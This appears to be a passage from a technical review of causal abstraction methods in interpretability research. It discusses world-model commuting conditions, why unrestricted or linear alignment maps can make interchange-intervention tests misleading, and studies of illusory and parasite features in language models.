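Transformers can also avoid computing each state from the previous one. If the combined effect of many actions has a simple summary, such as a sum, a layer may compute it directly from the whole list of actions. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* compares recurrent networks and transformers on a task in which a network sees some number of items and must produce the same number of responses. The recurrent networks learned to update a count at each step, raising it for each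 item and lowering it for each response. The two-layer transformers instead recomputed the count from the input at every step, in effect adding 1 for every item and −1 for every response, so their count can be right at every step even though no count causes the next.

If the state includes the activations for all earlier items, the homomorphism equation makes sense again. But f only adds to this record, and swapping the whole state means swapping the entire prompt. If researchers edit only the latest position, later positions can still recover the original state from the earlier ones. In Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, Li and colleagues found that editing the board state at the last position in one layer changed the predicted moves, but less reliably than repeating the edit in several layers. They suggest that unedited information from earlier positions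 leaked back in. A failed transition after an edit may therefore mean that the network has no correct transition, or that it takes its state from activations that were not edited.

### Latent world models

Other systems have an explicit state because engineers gave them one. A latent world model consists of an encoder, which turns observations such as camera images into a short list of numbers called a latent state, and a separate network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, state the condition that the two parts should satisfy. Write E for the encoder, a(o) for the observation that follows o after action a, and gₐ for the predicted effect of a on the latent state. Then

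E(a(o)) = gₐ(E(o)).

Acting and then encoding must give the same result as encoding and then predicting. If this holds exactly, the predicted effect of two actions in a row is provably the composition of their separate predicted effects, just as commuting squares can be joined side by side.

The map here runs from the world to the network, as in control theory, and the same trivial solution is possible. An encoder that gives every image the same latent state satisfies the condition. To prevent this, Ivashkov and colleagues also train the system to infer which action occurred from the latent states before and after it. In a simple world with one movable dot, the encoder then used essentially two of its 64 dimensions, one for each coordinate of the dot, and predictions over five actions stayed close to the encoded images.

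Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, rule out the trivial solution by definition. They call a latent world model faithful if it satisfies the commuting condition and maps different environment states to different latent states. Such a map can be inverted on the latent states it reaches, and the inverse also commutes with the dynamics, so a faithful model satisfies the condition in both directions, at least on those latent states.

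This is stricter than a shared model requires. When Ivashkov and colleagues added a second dot that moved randomly and did not respond to actions, the encoder largely ignored it. A latent state that omits the second dot cannot be faithful to the full environment, but it can be faithful to a simpler one that contains only the controllable dot. The right standard depends on whether someone will later ask about the second dot.

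Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the commuting condition over many steps by letting the model predict repeatedly from its own predictions and comparing the result with the encoding of what really happened. They call the agreement latent rollout consistency. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. But a model that encodes everything alike can also be easy to predict, so they check separately whether the true state can be decoded.

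An experiment with a simulated cart balancing a pole shows why both checks are necessary. Adding noise to the transitions while keeping the encoding perfect reduced rollout consistency and task performance, but decoders still recovered the state perfectly. The researchers then tested three existing designs, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple simulated control tasks, and concluded that none succeeded by modelling the environment's dynamics faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards despite poor rollouts. On the cart task, when the three designs were trained on images, their predictions all diverged from the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

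## Why unrestricted alignment maps make the test empty

Researchers choose the map from activations to high-level values in both commuting diagrams. DAS limits the choice to rotations and reflections of a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. A rotation may miss a variable that a network encodes along a curve, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, then under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task.

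The theorem concerns a relation called input-restricted distributed abstraction. "Distributed" means that each high-level variable gets its own coordinates after a reversible function, however complicated, recodes each layer's activations. "Input-restricted" means that interventions use only values that the network produces on some input, possibly after earlier interventions of the same kind. Interchange interventions test this relation, so the theorem applies to the evidence researchers usually collect, but it does not cover interventions that set the coordinates to arbitrary numbers.

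### The five assumptions

The possible inputs must be countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, which are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, and of digital images.

Different inputs must also produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights satisfy this condition with probability one, and a similar result by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers trained transformers. Other networks can violate it. ReLU, for example, turns all negative numbers into zero, so different inputs can end up with the same activations. But when Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 random inputs to a small trained ReLU network, no two produced the same activations.

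The third assumption is that every answer is reachable from every layer, meaning that some setting of the layer's activations makes the network rank that answer first. A language model whose vocabulary is much larger than its layers are wide may never rank some words first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The network must also be large enough for the algorithm. Each high-level variable needs its own neuron, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and each layer needs at least one spare neuron. Large networks have plenty of neurons but may have too few layers. An algorithm that updates a state 100 times in a row needs 100 successive layers.

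Finally, the network must solve the task. If base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so the network's ordinary answer has to match the algorithm's. None of the five assumptions concerns how the network arrives at its answer.

### How to build the map

A small example shows how the proof works. Let the inputs be two bits, a and b, with a correct answer of 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. One algorithm stores V = a and outputs 1 if V and b are both 1. A rival algorithm stores W, which is 1 if a and b are equal, and outputs 1 if a and W are both 1. The two algorithms give the same output on all four inputs but different outputs on some swaps. Take a = 0, b = 1 as the base and a = 1, b = 0 as the source. The first algorithm takes V = 1 from the source, keeps b = 1 from the base, and outputs 1. The rival takes W = 0 from the source and outputs 0.

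Suppose a network solves the task and has a hidden layer of two neurons whose joint activations are different for each input. We can number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4 and recode the activations for input n as the pair (n, n). The first coordinate stands for V, and the second is spare. Since the first coordinate identifies the input, a four-entry table can translate it into the value of V.

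The swap above has base input 2 and source input 3, so it produces the code (3, 2). No input has this code, so whoever builds the map can choose which activations it stands for. The code identifies both the source and the base, which determine that the first algorithm would output 1. The builder can then pick unused activations from which the network also outputs 1. Once all 12 mixed codes have activations chosen this way, every swap succeeds. To show that the same network implements the rival algorithm, the builder lets (3, 2) stand for activations from which the network outputs 0, and chooses activations for the other mixed codes to match the rival's outputs.

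The general proof repeats this layer by layer. Inputs and earlier interventions can produce only countably many activation patterns in a layer, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so each pattern can have a code that any one of its coordinates identifies. Spare coordinates preserve the information about the base when other coordinates change. Activations close enough to those that produce a given answer also produce that answer, so there are enough unused points for all the mixed codes. The remaining points can then be matched one to one so that the map is reversible everywhere.

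Building such a map requires running the algorithm on every combination of base and source, then finding activations that make the network output the result. The network only needs to keep a record of its input and be able to produce each answer. The argument from uncountability is an idealisation, because real computers store activations with limited precision. But 16 neurons with 32 bits each still have 2⁵¹² possible settings, enough for a great many swaps.

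Some questionable maps are less contrived. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit for hierarchical equality, the earlier task with two pairs of shapes. The circuit has two internal bits. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ holds the final answer, which the output copies. Neither bit records whether the second pair matches, but the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. One can therefore reversibly recode (D₁, D₂) as D₁ together with the bit "D₁ equals D₂". Under this recoding, the circuit passes every swap for the algorithm that compares each pair separately. For instance, if both pairs match, switching the second comparison to false means switching D₂ to false, and the output correctly becomes false.

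### Experiments with reversible networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and scored them on held-out swaps. With the simplest, the identity map, they kept the original neurons and only searched for the best group of them. The next was an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The most flexible was a RevNet, a neural network whose layers can be run backwards, so it is reversible at any size.

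The first task was hierarchical equality, with each object given as four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was right more than 99% of the time. With an orthogonal map, IIA for the algorithm that computes both comparisons fell substantially in the third layer. One would normally infer from this drop that the network had combined the comparisons by then. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer showed where the network combines the comparisons.

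In networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer. Guessing gives roughly 50%, because about half the correct answers are "true". The theorem does not cover this case, since an untrained network does not solve the task. No map could be right on every possible swap, because swapping an input with itself leaves the network's answer unchanged, even when it is wrong. But a randomly drawn base and source are almost never the same input, and when they differ, the map can turn the mixture of the two into activations that give the right answer.

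Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in language models, using the openly available Pythia family in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task is to complete prompts with the right name. After a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, for example, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the name. With RevNet maps on the middle layer, IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after full training, but the RevNet could still align them with the high-level model. Its accuracy was lower than before training.

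Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to follow a known algorithm. Each input was six objects in three consecutive pairs, and the answer was "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one other pair did too. One algorithm checks whether the middle and first pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks the middle pair separately from "first pair or last pair". In a network trained to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, an orthogonal map gave that algorithm an IIA of essentially 100% there, against about 75% for the second. In a network trained on the second algorithm, that algorithm scored essentially 100% and the first about 65%. With a RevNet as the map, both differences nearly disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the results on untrained networks, because the experimenters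 knew which algorithm should score higher.

Flexible maps did not always succeed. In hierarchical equality, accuracy for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. When trained on 1,280,000 swaps, the RevNet reached at most 55% accuracy on those same swaps. When trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99% on them, so it could memorise a small set but not fit the large one. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the required map is too complicated for a RevNet of that size. In the third layer, the closest activations were about 0.0003 apart for inputs with the same two comparison results and about 0.015 apart for inputs with different results. The identity of the first object was apparently still present, but in differences so small that the RevNet could hardly use them.

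### Limits on the map

Going back to linear maps, on the assumption that networks encode variables in linear directions, is an obvious but partial remedy. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to do the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet map had nearly perfect IIA throughout the model's training, starting from random weights, whereas the IIA of an orthogonal map rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end. But the orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that this map, too, was computing part of the task. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also fit spurious features.

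Linear maps can also miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in onion-like layers, with the direction of a vector encoding the symbol and its length encoding the position. As of 2025 they knew of no non-linearly encoded variable in a pretrained large language model, but this is hard to interpret because most researchers look only for linear encodings. If a linear search fails, the network may lack the variable or encode it non-linearly. If researchers then succeed with a more flexible map, the success may come from the map rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

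Researchers could instead take the complexity of the map into account. Simpler maps reached a high IIA as training went on. One- and two-layer RevNets eventually fitted the Pythia model perfectly, and simpler maps improved similarly on hierarchical equality. This suggests that training makes the relevant variables easier to read and manipulate. A curve of IIA against map complexity, with an untrained network for comparison, would therefore be more informative than a single accuracy. The eight-layer RevNet scores about the same on trained and untrained models, so it fails this comparison. However, nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who used probes faced the same question and never settled it.

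The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends taking the limits from theories of the subject matter, and gives examples from the study of speech sounds and word structure. For the robot, such a limit could require that moving one column to the right change the activations in the same way everywhere on the grid. Fixing the limit in advance prevents researchers from loosening it until their hypothesis passes. But a network may not encode language or space the way a theory describes them, so a failed search could mean that the limit is wrong rather than the hypothesis.

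### A network that only records its history

Sutter and colleagues' theorem concerns a single computation from input to output. A similar problem arises for the homomorphism equation, although the argument for this does not come from the cited works. Suppose a recurrent network always starts in the same state, and different lists of actions always lead to different states. Then there is a function r that recovers, from any state the network can reach, the list of actions that led to it. Take any environment that accepts the same actions, with rule F and a fixed starting state. Let sim(w) be the state the environment reaches after the list w, and define

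h(x) = sim(r(x)).

In words, h recovers the history and then simulates the world. If x is the network's state after w, then f(x, a) is its state after w followed by a. Therefore

h(f(x, a)) = sim(w followed by a) = F(sim(w), a) = F(h(x), a).

Whatever rule F is, the square commutes exactly for every reachable state and every action. The map h is the same at every step, so requiring one map for all steps does not remove the problem.

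For example, let the network's state be a single number that starts at 0, and let f(x, a) = (x + a)/10. The actions are 1 for "move", 2 for "turn left" and 3 for "turn right". After "move, turn left, move, turn right", the state is 0.3121, whose digits list the actions from last to first. A map that reads the digits from right to left and applies each action to a robot satisfies the equation on any grid. A different map turns the same number into a bank balance, where action 1 deposits ten pounds, action 2 withdraws five and action 3 does nothing.

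The network that stored a list of past instructions was an earlier example of this kind. Any network that never gives two histories the same state also stores that list in some form, trained or not. Transformers do this if their state includes the activations for all earlier items. Swapping whole states does not expose the problem, because it only gives the network the state from another history. Comparing outputs as well would exclude the decimal network, which has no outputs, but not a network that predicts accurately.

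Putnam raised a related worry about physical computation in 1988. He argued that every ordinary open system, including a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the version without inputs, signals from natural clocks ensure that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. Its first, third and fifth states can then be labeled A and its second, fourth and sixth states B, so that it counts as alternating between A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts the premise about clocks for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion, because such labels cover only one run and an implementation must also make the right transitions in runs that never happen. Chalmers also requires separate parts of the system to correspond to separate parts of the machine's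 state. The history-recording network meets the first requirement, since h is correct for every possible list of actions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem also gives each variable its own coordinates and allows interventions on them, so Geiger and colleagues consider it a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

They also compare it to internal model principles, which likewise put no restriction on the map. The comparison fits Hepburn and Wonham's theorem less well than some of the other results, because there the states that occur together during successful regulation determine the map ν, so nobody can choose it to suit a hypothesis.

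### States that recur

The argument fails if two different histories lead to the same network state, because r cannot distinguish them. Then h assigns both histories the same environment state, so the equation can hold only if the environment also ends up in the same state after both. For example, if "turn left, turn right" returns the network to its starting state, the equation can hold only if it also returns the environment to its starting state, however complicated h is.

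This is why a network that counts modulo 8 can map onto a counter modulo 4 but not onto one modulo 3. Eight increments return the network to its starting state, but they don't return the modulo 3 counter to its own. If a network has finitely many reachable states, there must be many cases where different histories lead to the same state, since there are infinitely many histories. This also happens in the decimal network if it keeps only 16 digits, because each action after the sixteenth pushes out the oldest digit.

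In large networks with real-valued activations, exact recurrences may be too rare to be useful, but limits on the readout h can make near-recurrences count too. If h cannot distinguish decimal states that agree in their first three digits, it can read only the last three actions, and no simulator can recover the robot's position from those. For a network that tracks a taxi, one could check whether activations after different routes to the same corner are closer to each other than to activations for other corners, and whether swapping these same-corner activations leaves later predictions unchanged. A network that passes has discarded differences between routes that do not affect the future, as the city's dynamics require.

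The computation inside h also needs a limit, because many functions that distinguish only coarse differences could still replay a short history. We can compare h with the simplest program that computes the environment's state directly from the list of actions. If h takes as much work as that program, the network has not made the state any easier to obtain. Li and colleagues similarly require that no equally simple function can read the world model directly from the input. The number of steps matters because a longer history takes more work to replay, while a state that the network has kept up to date need not take more work to read.

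### Testing the map on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, since building it takes complete information about the network and the swaps. But their learned maps generalised to new inputs. The high IIAs for untrained networks were measured on held-out swaps. Sutter and colleagues do not know why this happens and leave the question to later work.

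In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also occur in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they found no map that worked for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, a RevNet still reached an IIA of 100%, and an orthogonal map did reasonably well. So whether generalisation distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

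Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation must generalise, but they don't require this for implementation. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible recoding, since the recoding lets people control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. Such a claim may still explain little. Suppose a child can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child uses a general algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to be able to do it with arrows that point up or down too. A map built only to fit shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help to predict how a language model will handle variants of a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

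Generalisation is a weaker safeguard for claims about dynamics. It excludes a map that works like a table of memorised histories. But the map for the decimal network combines a rule for reading digits with a simulator, so it gives the right state after histories of any length, including untested ones. Excluding this map requires limits on the readout.

Even very simple maps can mislead if the tested inputs are too similar. An online discussion of causal abstraction gives an example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂. The low-level model copies X₁ to a middle variable and then to the output, ignoring X₂, but in every test both inputs are 0 or both are 1. Suppose a high-level model's input corresponds to X₂, and the model copies it to a middle variable and then to the output. This model agrees with the low-level model on both tested inputs and under interventions on the middle variable. But if X₁ is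 1 and X₂ is 0, it predicts 0 while the actual output is 1. Limiting the map's complexity would not help, because the map only picks out individual variables. Restricting the explanation to cases where X₁ equals X₂ would make its predictions correct, but it would still identify the wrong cause.

Tests of world models can have the same flaw. If every tested program moves the robot along an empty row without turning, the robot's column always equals its starting column plus the number of instructions so far. A network that only counts instructions then passes as one that tracks position. Testing programs with turns, or adding a wall that stops the robot while the instructions continue, would distinguish the two networks.

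## Why linear alignment maps can still be wrong or not unique

If the alignment map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can pass as an implementation of any algorithm for that task. Rotations and other linear maps are much more restricted, but three problems remain. Two maps can differ only in how they label the world's states, one network can pass as an implementation of several algorithms, and swapping activations can create a path from input to output that the network does not otherwise use.

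### Relabelled states

Suppose a map h satisfies the homomorphism equation for an environment with rule F. Let π be a relabelling of the environment's states that preserves the transitions, so that relabelling and then advancing gives the same state as advancing and then relabelling. Then

π(h(f(x, a))) = π(F(h(x), a)) = F(π(h(x)), a),

so h followed by π satisfies the equation too. If π also leaves every output unchanged, the relabelled map passes every interchange intervention that the original passes.

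An environment might have four states, 0 to 3, and advance by one at each step, returning from 3 to 0. There are 24 ways to relabel the states, but only four preserve this cycle, because the new label of state 0 determines all the others. Reversing the order fails because the relabelled cycle would run backwards. If the environment has two actions, one forward and one back, and researchers may also choose which action is which, reversals work too, giving eight valid relabellings.

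Outputs remove some or all of the four:

| Output in states 0, 1, 2, 3 | Relabellings that remain |
|---|---|
| none | 4 |
| even, odd, even, odd | 2 |
| on, on, off, off | 1 |
| on, off, off, off | 1 |

The lamp in the third row has only two settings, but it rules out every relabelling except the identity, because each state starts a different sequence of settings. The same holds in general if, as in the earlier proof about outputs, for any two different states some sequence of actions leads to different outputs. A state and its relabelled counterpart always produce the same outputs, so they must then be the same state. Telling the network its starting state also fixes the labels, if every other state can be reached from there.

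A robot on an empty eight-by-eight grid has the same symmetry if its only output is whether it faces a wall. Rotating its position and heading by 90, 180 or 270 degrees about the grid's center preserves every transition and output. For example, a 180-degree rotation changes "column 3, row 5, east" into "column 6, row 4, west". Moving forward from these states leads to "column 4, row 5, east" and "column 5, row 4, west", which are related by the same rotation. One obstacle anywhere on the grid breaks all three symmetries because each rotation moves every square to a different place.

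The ambiguity is harmless if the claim is only that the network follows the robot's movements, because all four maps make the same predictions about them. It matters when someone relies on the labels, for instance by reading "east" from the network and sending a person east. It can also mislead a researcher who fits maps separately to two networks, because the maps may differ by a quarter turn even though the networks represent the grid in the same way.

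DAS has a continuous version of this freedom. Its swap depends on the matrix Q only through the product QᵀQ, and rotating the reserved coordinates among themselves leaves that product unchanged. Perfect IIA for a two-dimensional "position" subspace therefore doesn't determine which direction within it represents the column.

### Several algorithms in one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found many competing explanations even after setting aside trivial relabellings such as swapping 0 and 1. The paper studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs A and B is true.

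The first of their two searches started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", then requires both to be true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then requires either to be true. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100% on the same network, under 159 different assignments of neurons in total. The assignments used the network's own neurons without any rotation, so a flexible change of coordinates cannot explain why both algorithms fit.

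The second search started from the network. Méloux and colleagues enumerated its subnetworks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

They repeated both searches on networks of different sizes trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in the first search and from 38 to 910,000 in the second. These medians exclude networks where a search found none. The second count is a lower bound, because they examined only the sparser subnetworks. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment in the first search, and none had exactly one reading in the second.

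The totals exaggerate the conflict somewhat. If one layer passes a value to the next, a researcher can swap it at either layer, so finding it in both places is not a contradiction. XOR also has only four noise-free inputs, so swapping one variable gives just 16 base-source pairs on which a wrong algorithm could fail. However, the two XOR algorithms are incompatible accounts of what the network computes, and perfect IIA did not show which was right. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though not significantly beyond four gates.

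Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network can serve that purpose, and physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. If the goal is understanding, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for all of the network's states and justifying whatever the explanation leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation was not enough to narrow the candidates to one.

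A network that seems to represent one feature of the world state may instead represent another that always occurs with it. On an empty grid, "column 3" and "five free squares to the east" always go together, so only tests with obstacles can show which of them the network tracks.

### Paths that a swap creates

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap may succeed by activating something the network normally leaves unused. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0.

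Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between the first two units. The first unit is 4 higher in the source than in the base, and the second unit is the same in both. The swap splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each of the base's first two units. The hidden units now hold 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would give the same output, but here the third unit still holds 1.

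Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They used the task from the Pythia experiments, in which the model completes a sentence that mentions two names and repeats one of them, and the correct answer is the other name. Earlier research had found that some of GPT-2's attention heads, components that copy information between positions in the text, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. They add this signal to the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of a transformer's components, and heads in later layers read it. The feed-forward block in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

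Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in that block and another in the residual stream just after it. The block has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. In the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if three of the heads known to read the signal could not detect changes along it. They measured the percentage by which a swap reduced GPT-2's average preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

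| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Entire activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect of the block's direction but almost none of the effect of the residual stream's direction. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so the block may not have learned anything about names. They expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

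Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a faithful direction can fail the same test. In the copying network, the third unit's direction also has a disconnected part, since raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Once they remove that part, a swap from 5 into 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the original effect. They conclude that real representations will often have a disconnected part, because nothing forces activations to vary only in directions that affect later computation.

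Wu and colleagues get the 20% because they don't rescale the direction after removing its disconnected part, which shortens it. If the direction is restored to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues do, the swap gives 5, the full effect, rather than the even larger loss that Wu and colleagues predict in a footnote. But the swap also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because this network's output depends on a single direction and the connected part of every other direction lies along it. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test separates faithful directions from illusory ones, though the general point about disconnected parts still stands.

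Wu and colleagues also note that swapping the block's direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a reduction of nearly half is substantial for one component, since several components contribute to the answer. Makelov and colleagues concede that what counts as illusory depends on the choice of units. Rotating the hidden layer of the copying network turns the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, the corresponding rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block with the residual stream, and they consider the boundary between the two meaningful.

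The last column of the table gives evidence that does not depend on this dispute. Swapping the block's entire activation, which includes the learned direction, slightly strengthened GPT-2's preference for the correct name. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proved that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole when the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. If the effects added exactly in GPT-2's block, the rest would contribute about −55 percentage points.

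The usual DAS training favours such parts because its loss keeps falling as the effect grows. In one example by Tanyel and Ayvaz, a learned direction in the last internal state of a small language model shifted its classification of a film review three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess. A larger effect than full replacement does not prove that a direction is illusory, since the residual stream's direction also had one in this example, but it is not evidence that the direction isolates a variable especially well.

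### Parasite features

The copying network needs a direction that is always inactive on ordinary inputs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a spurious variable can arise without one. It needs a discriminating direction, along which activations separate according to some property of the input, and a steering direction, along which a change alters the output. A linear map can combine the two into one variable even if the network never uses the discriminating direction to set the steering direction.

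Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, so that "the key" leads to "is" and "the keys" to "are". They then add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. The false hypothesis under consideration is that a masculine subject calls for "is" and a feminine one for "are".

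To see how a map can support this hypothesis, suppose the model's activation along its number direction is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones. "The man" then has gender −1 and number −0.5, and "the woman" has gender 1 and number −0.5. Along the direction halfway between gender and number, replacing the value for "the man" with the value for "the woman" adds 1 to both coordinates. Number rises to 0.5, the value for plural subjects, so the model continues with "are". The two subjects differ only in the inert gender neuron, but the swap turns part of that difference into a change in number.

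A linear map that is not a rotation can make the state produced by an intervention harder to distinguish from a normal one than a rotation would. Let the map's first coordinate be gender and its second be number minus half of gender. For "the man", the second coordinate is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Setting gender to 1 and keeping the second coordinate at 0 puts number at 0.5. In these two directions, the result is exactly the model's state for "the women".

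Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists under conditions on how the activations are spread out. Along the discriminating direction, the two classes must lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than d away. Along the steering direction, values above t must produce one output and values below −t the other. Let M be the largest distance from zero of any activation along the steering direction, g the smallest distance of any activation from a steering threshold, and w the largest difference within a class along the discriminating direction. The condition is

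(M + t) / 2d < g / w.

The map multiplies a difference along the discriminating direction by some factor c and adds the result along the steering direction. A swap between classes must move every activation past the far threshold, and it does if 2dc > M + t. A swap within a class must leave the output unchanged, and it does if cw < g. The inequality guarantees that some c satisfies both conditions. A rotation can also satisfy them, but the one in the proof fixes c at ½, so the classes must lie further apart, with d > M + t, and activations within each class must not vary too much.

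The theorem does not require the two directions to be unrelated, so a variable that the network really uses can also meet its conditions. Calling a variable parasitic therefore requires a separate argument that the directions operate independently. Sutter and colleagues propose two criteria, either of which should generally be enough. The first is that the two properties are conceptually and causally unrelated in the data, as a subject's gender and an English verb's number are. The second is that the directions do not interact in the network's computation, so that moving along the discriminating direction does not shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output. Sutter and colleagues do not define independence formally, and a network could also process related properties separately.

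They tested the gender-to-verb hypothesis on trained models without adding a neuron. Their maps rotate the activations, apply a further linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swap one of those two. On Pythia-1b, these maps had strong effects across layers and outperformed rotations. On Qwen2-1.5b, they multiplied the odds of the verb form that the hypothesis predicts by about 17 at the best layer, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. On GPT-2 Medium, rotations and the more flexible maps both multiplied the odds by about 12 or 13.

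The second task is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed its variable, the carry in addition. To add 27 and 64, one adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. A published benchmark suggested that language models might compute this carry. If they do, replacing it with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves these sums almost perfectly, but researchers had not found a carry variable in it using rotations. Sutter and colleagues found one with their maps, using 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs.

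Two further results suggest that this variable is parasitic. Removing its two-dimensional subspace at layer 20 reduced Llama's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is not conclusive. Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. No method of addition uses a carry to add 7, so success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses one to add 10. Llama might still represent a carry in some non-linear way.

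These cases differ from the earlier illusion in what the two directions do on ordinary inputs. In Makelov and colleagues' account, the discriminating direction is disconnected from the output and the steering direction is dormant. In a parasite feature, the discriminating direction may encode something the network uses for other tasks, and the steering direction may always be active. The two directions may also belong to different concepts and need not be perpendicular. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusion as a special case.

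### Activations outside the normal range

One can check whether the swapped activations resemble any that the network produces by itself. In the copying network they do not, because the swap sets the second unit to 2, and that unit is 0 for every input. Comparing the result with that of swapping the whole activation would miss this problem, since swapping all three units also gives 5.

Unusual activations are common even in sound experiments. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate why with a simple example. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius 1. An intervention that takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, produce such unusual activations.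 These are harmless if the change has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer, or changes behaviour that the test does not measure. Whether a change is harmless can depend on the claim being tested, because one that does not affect the output may still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

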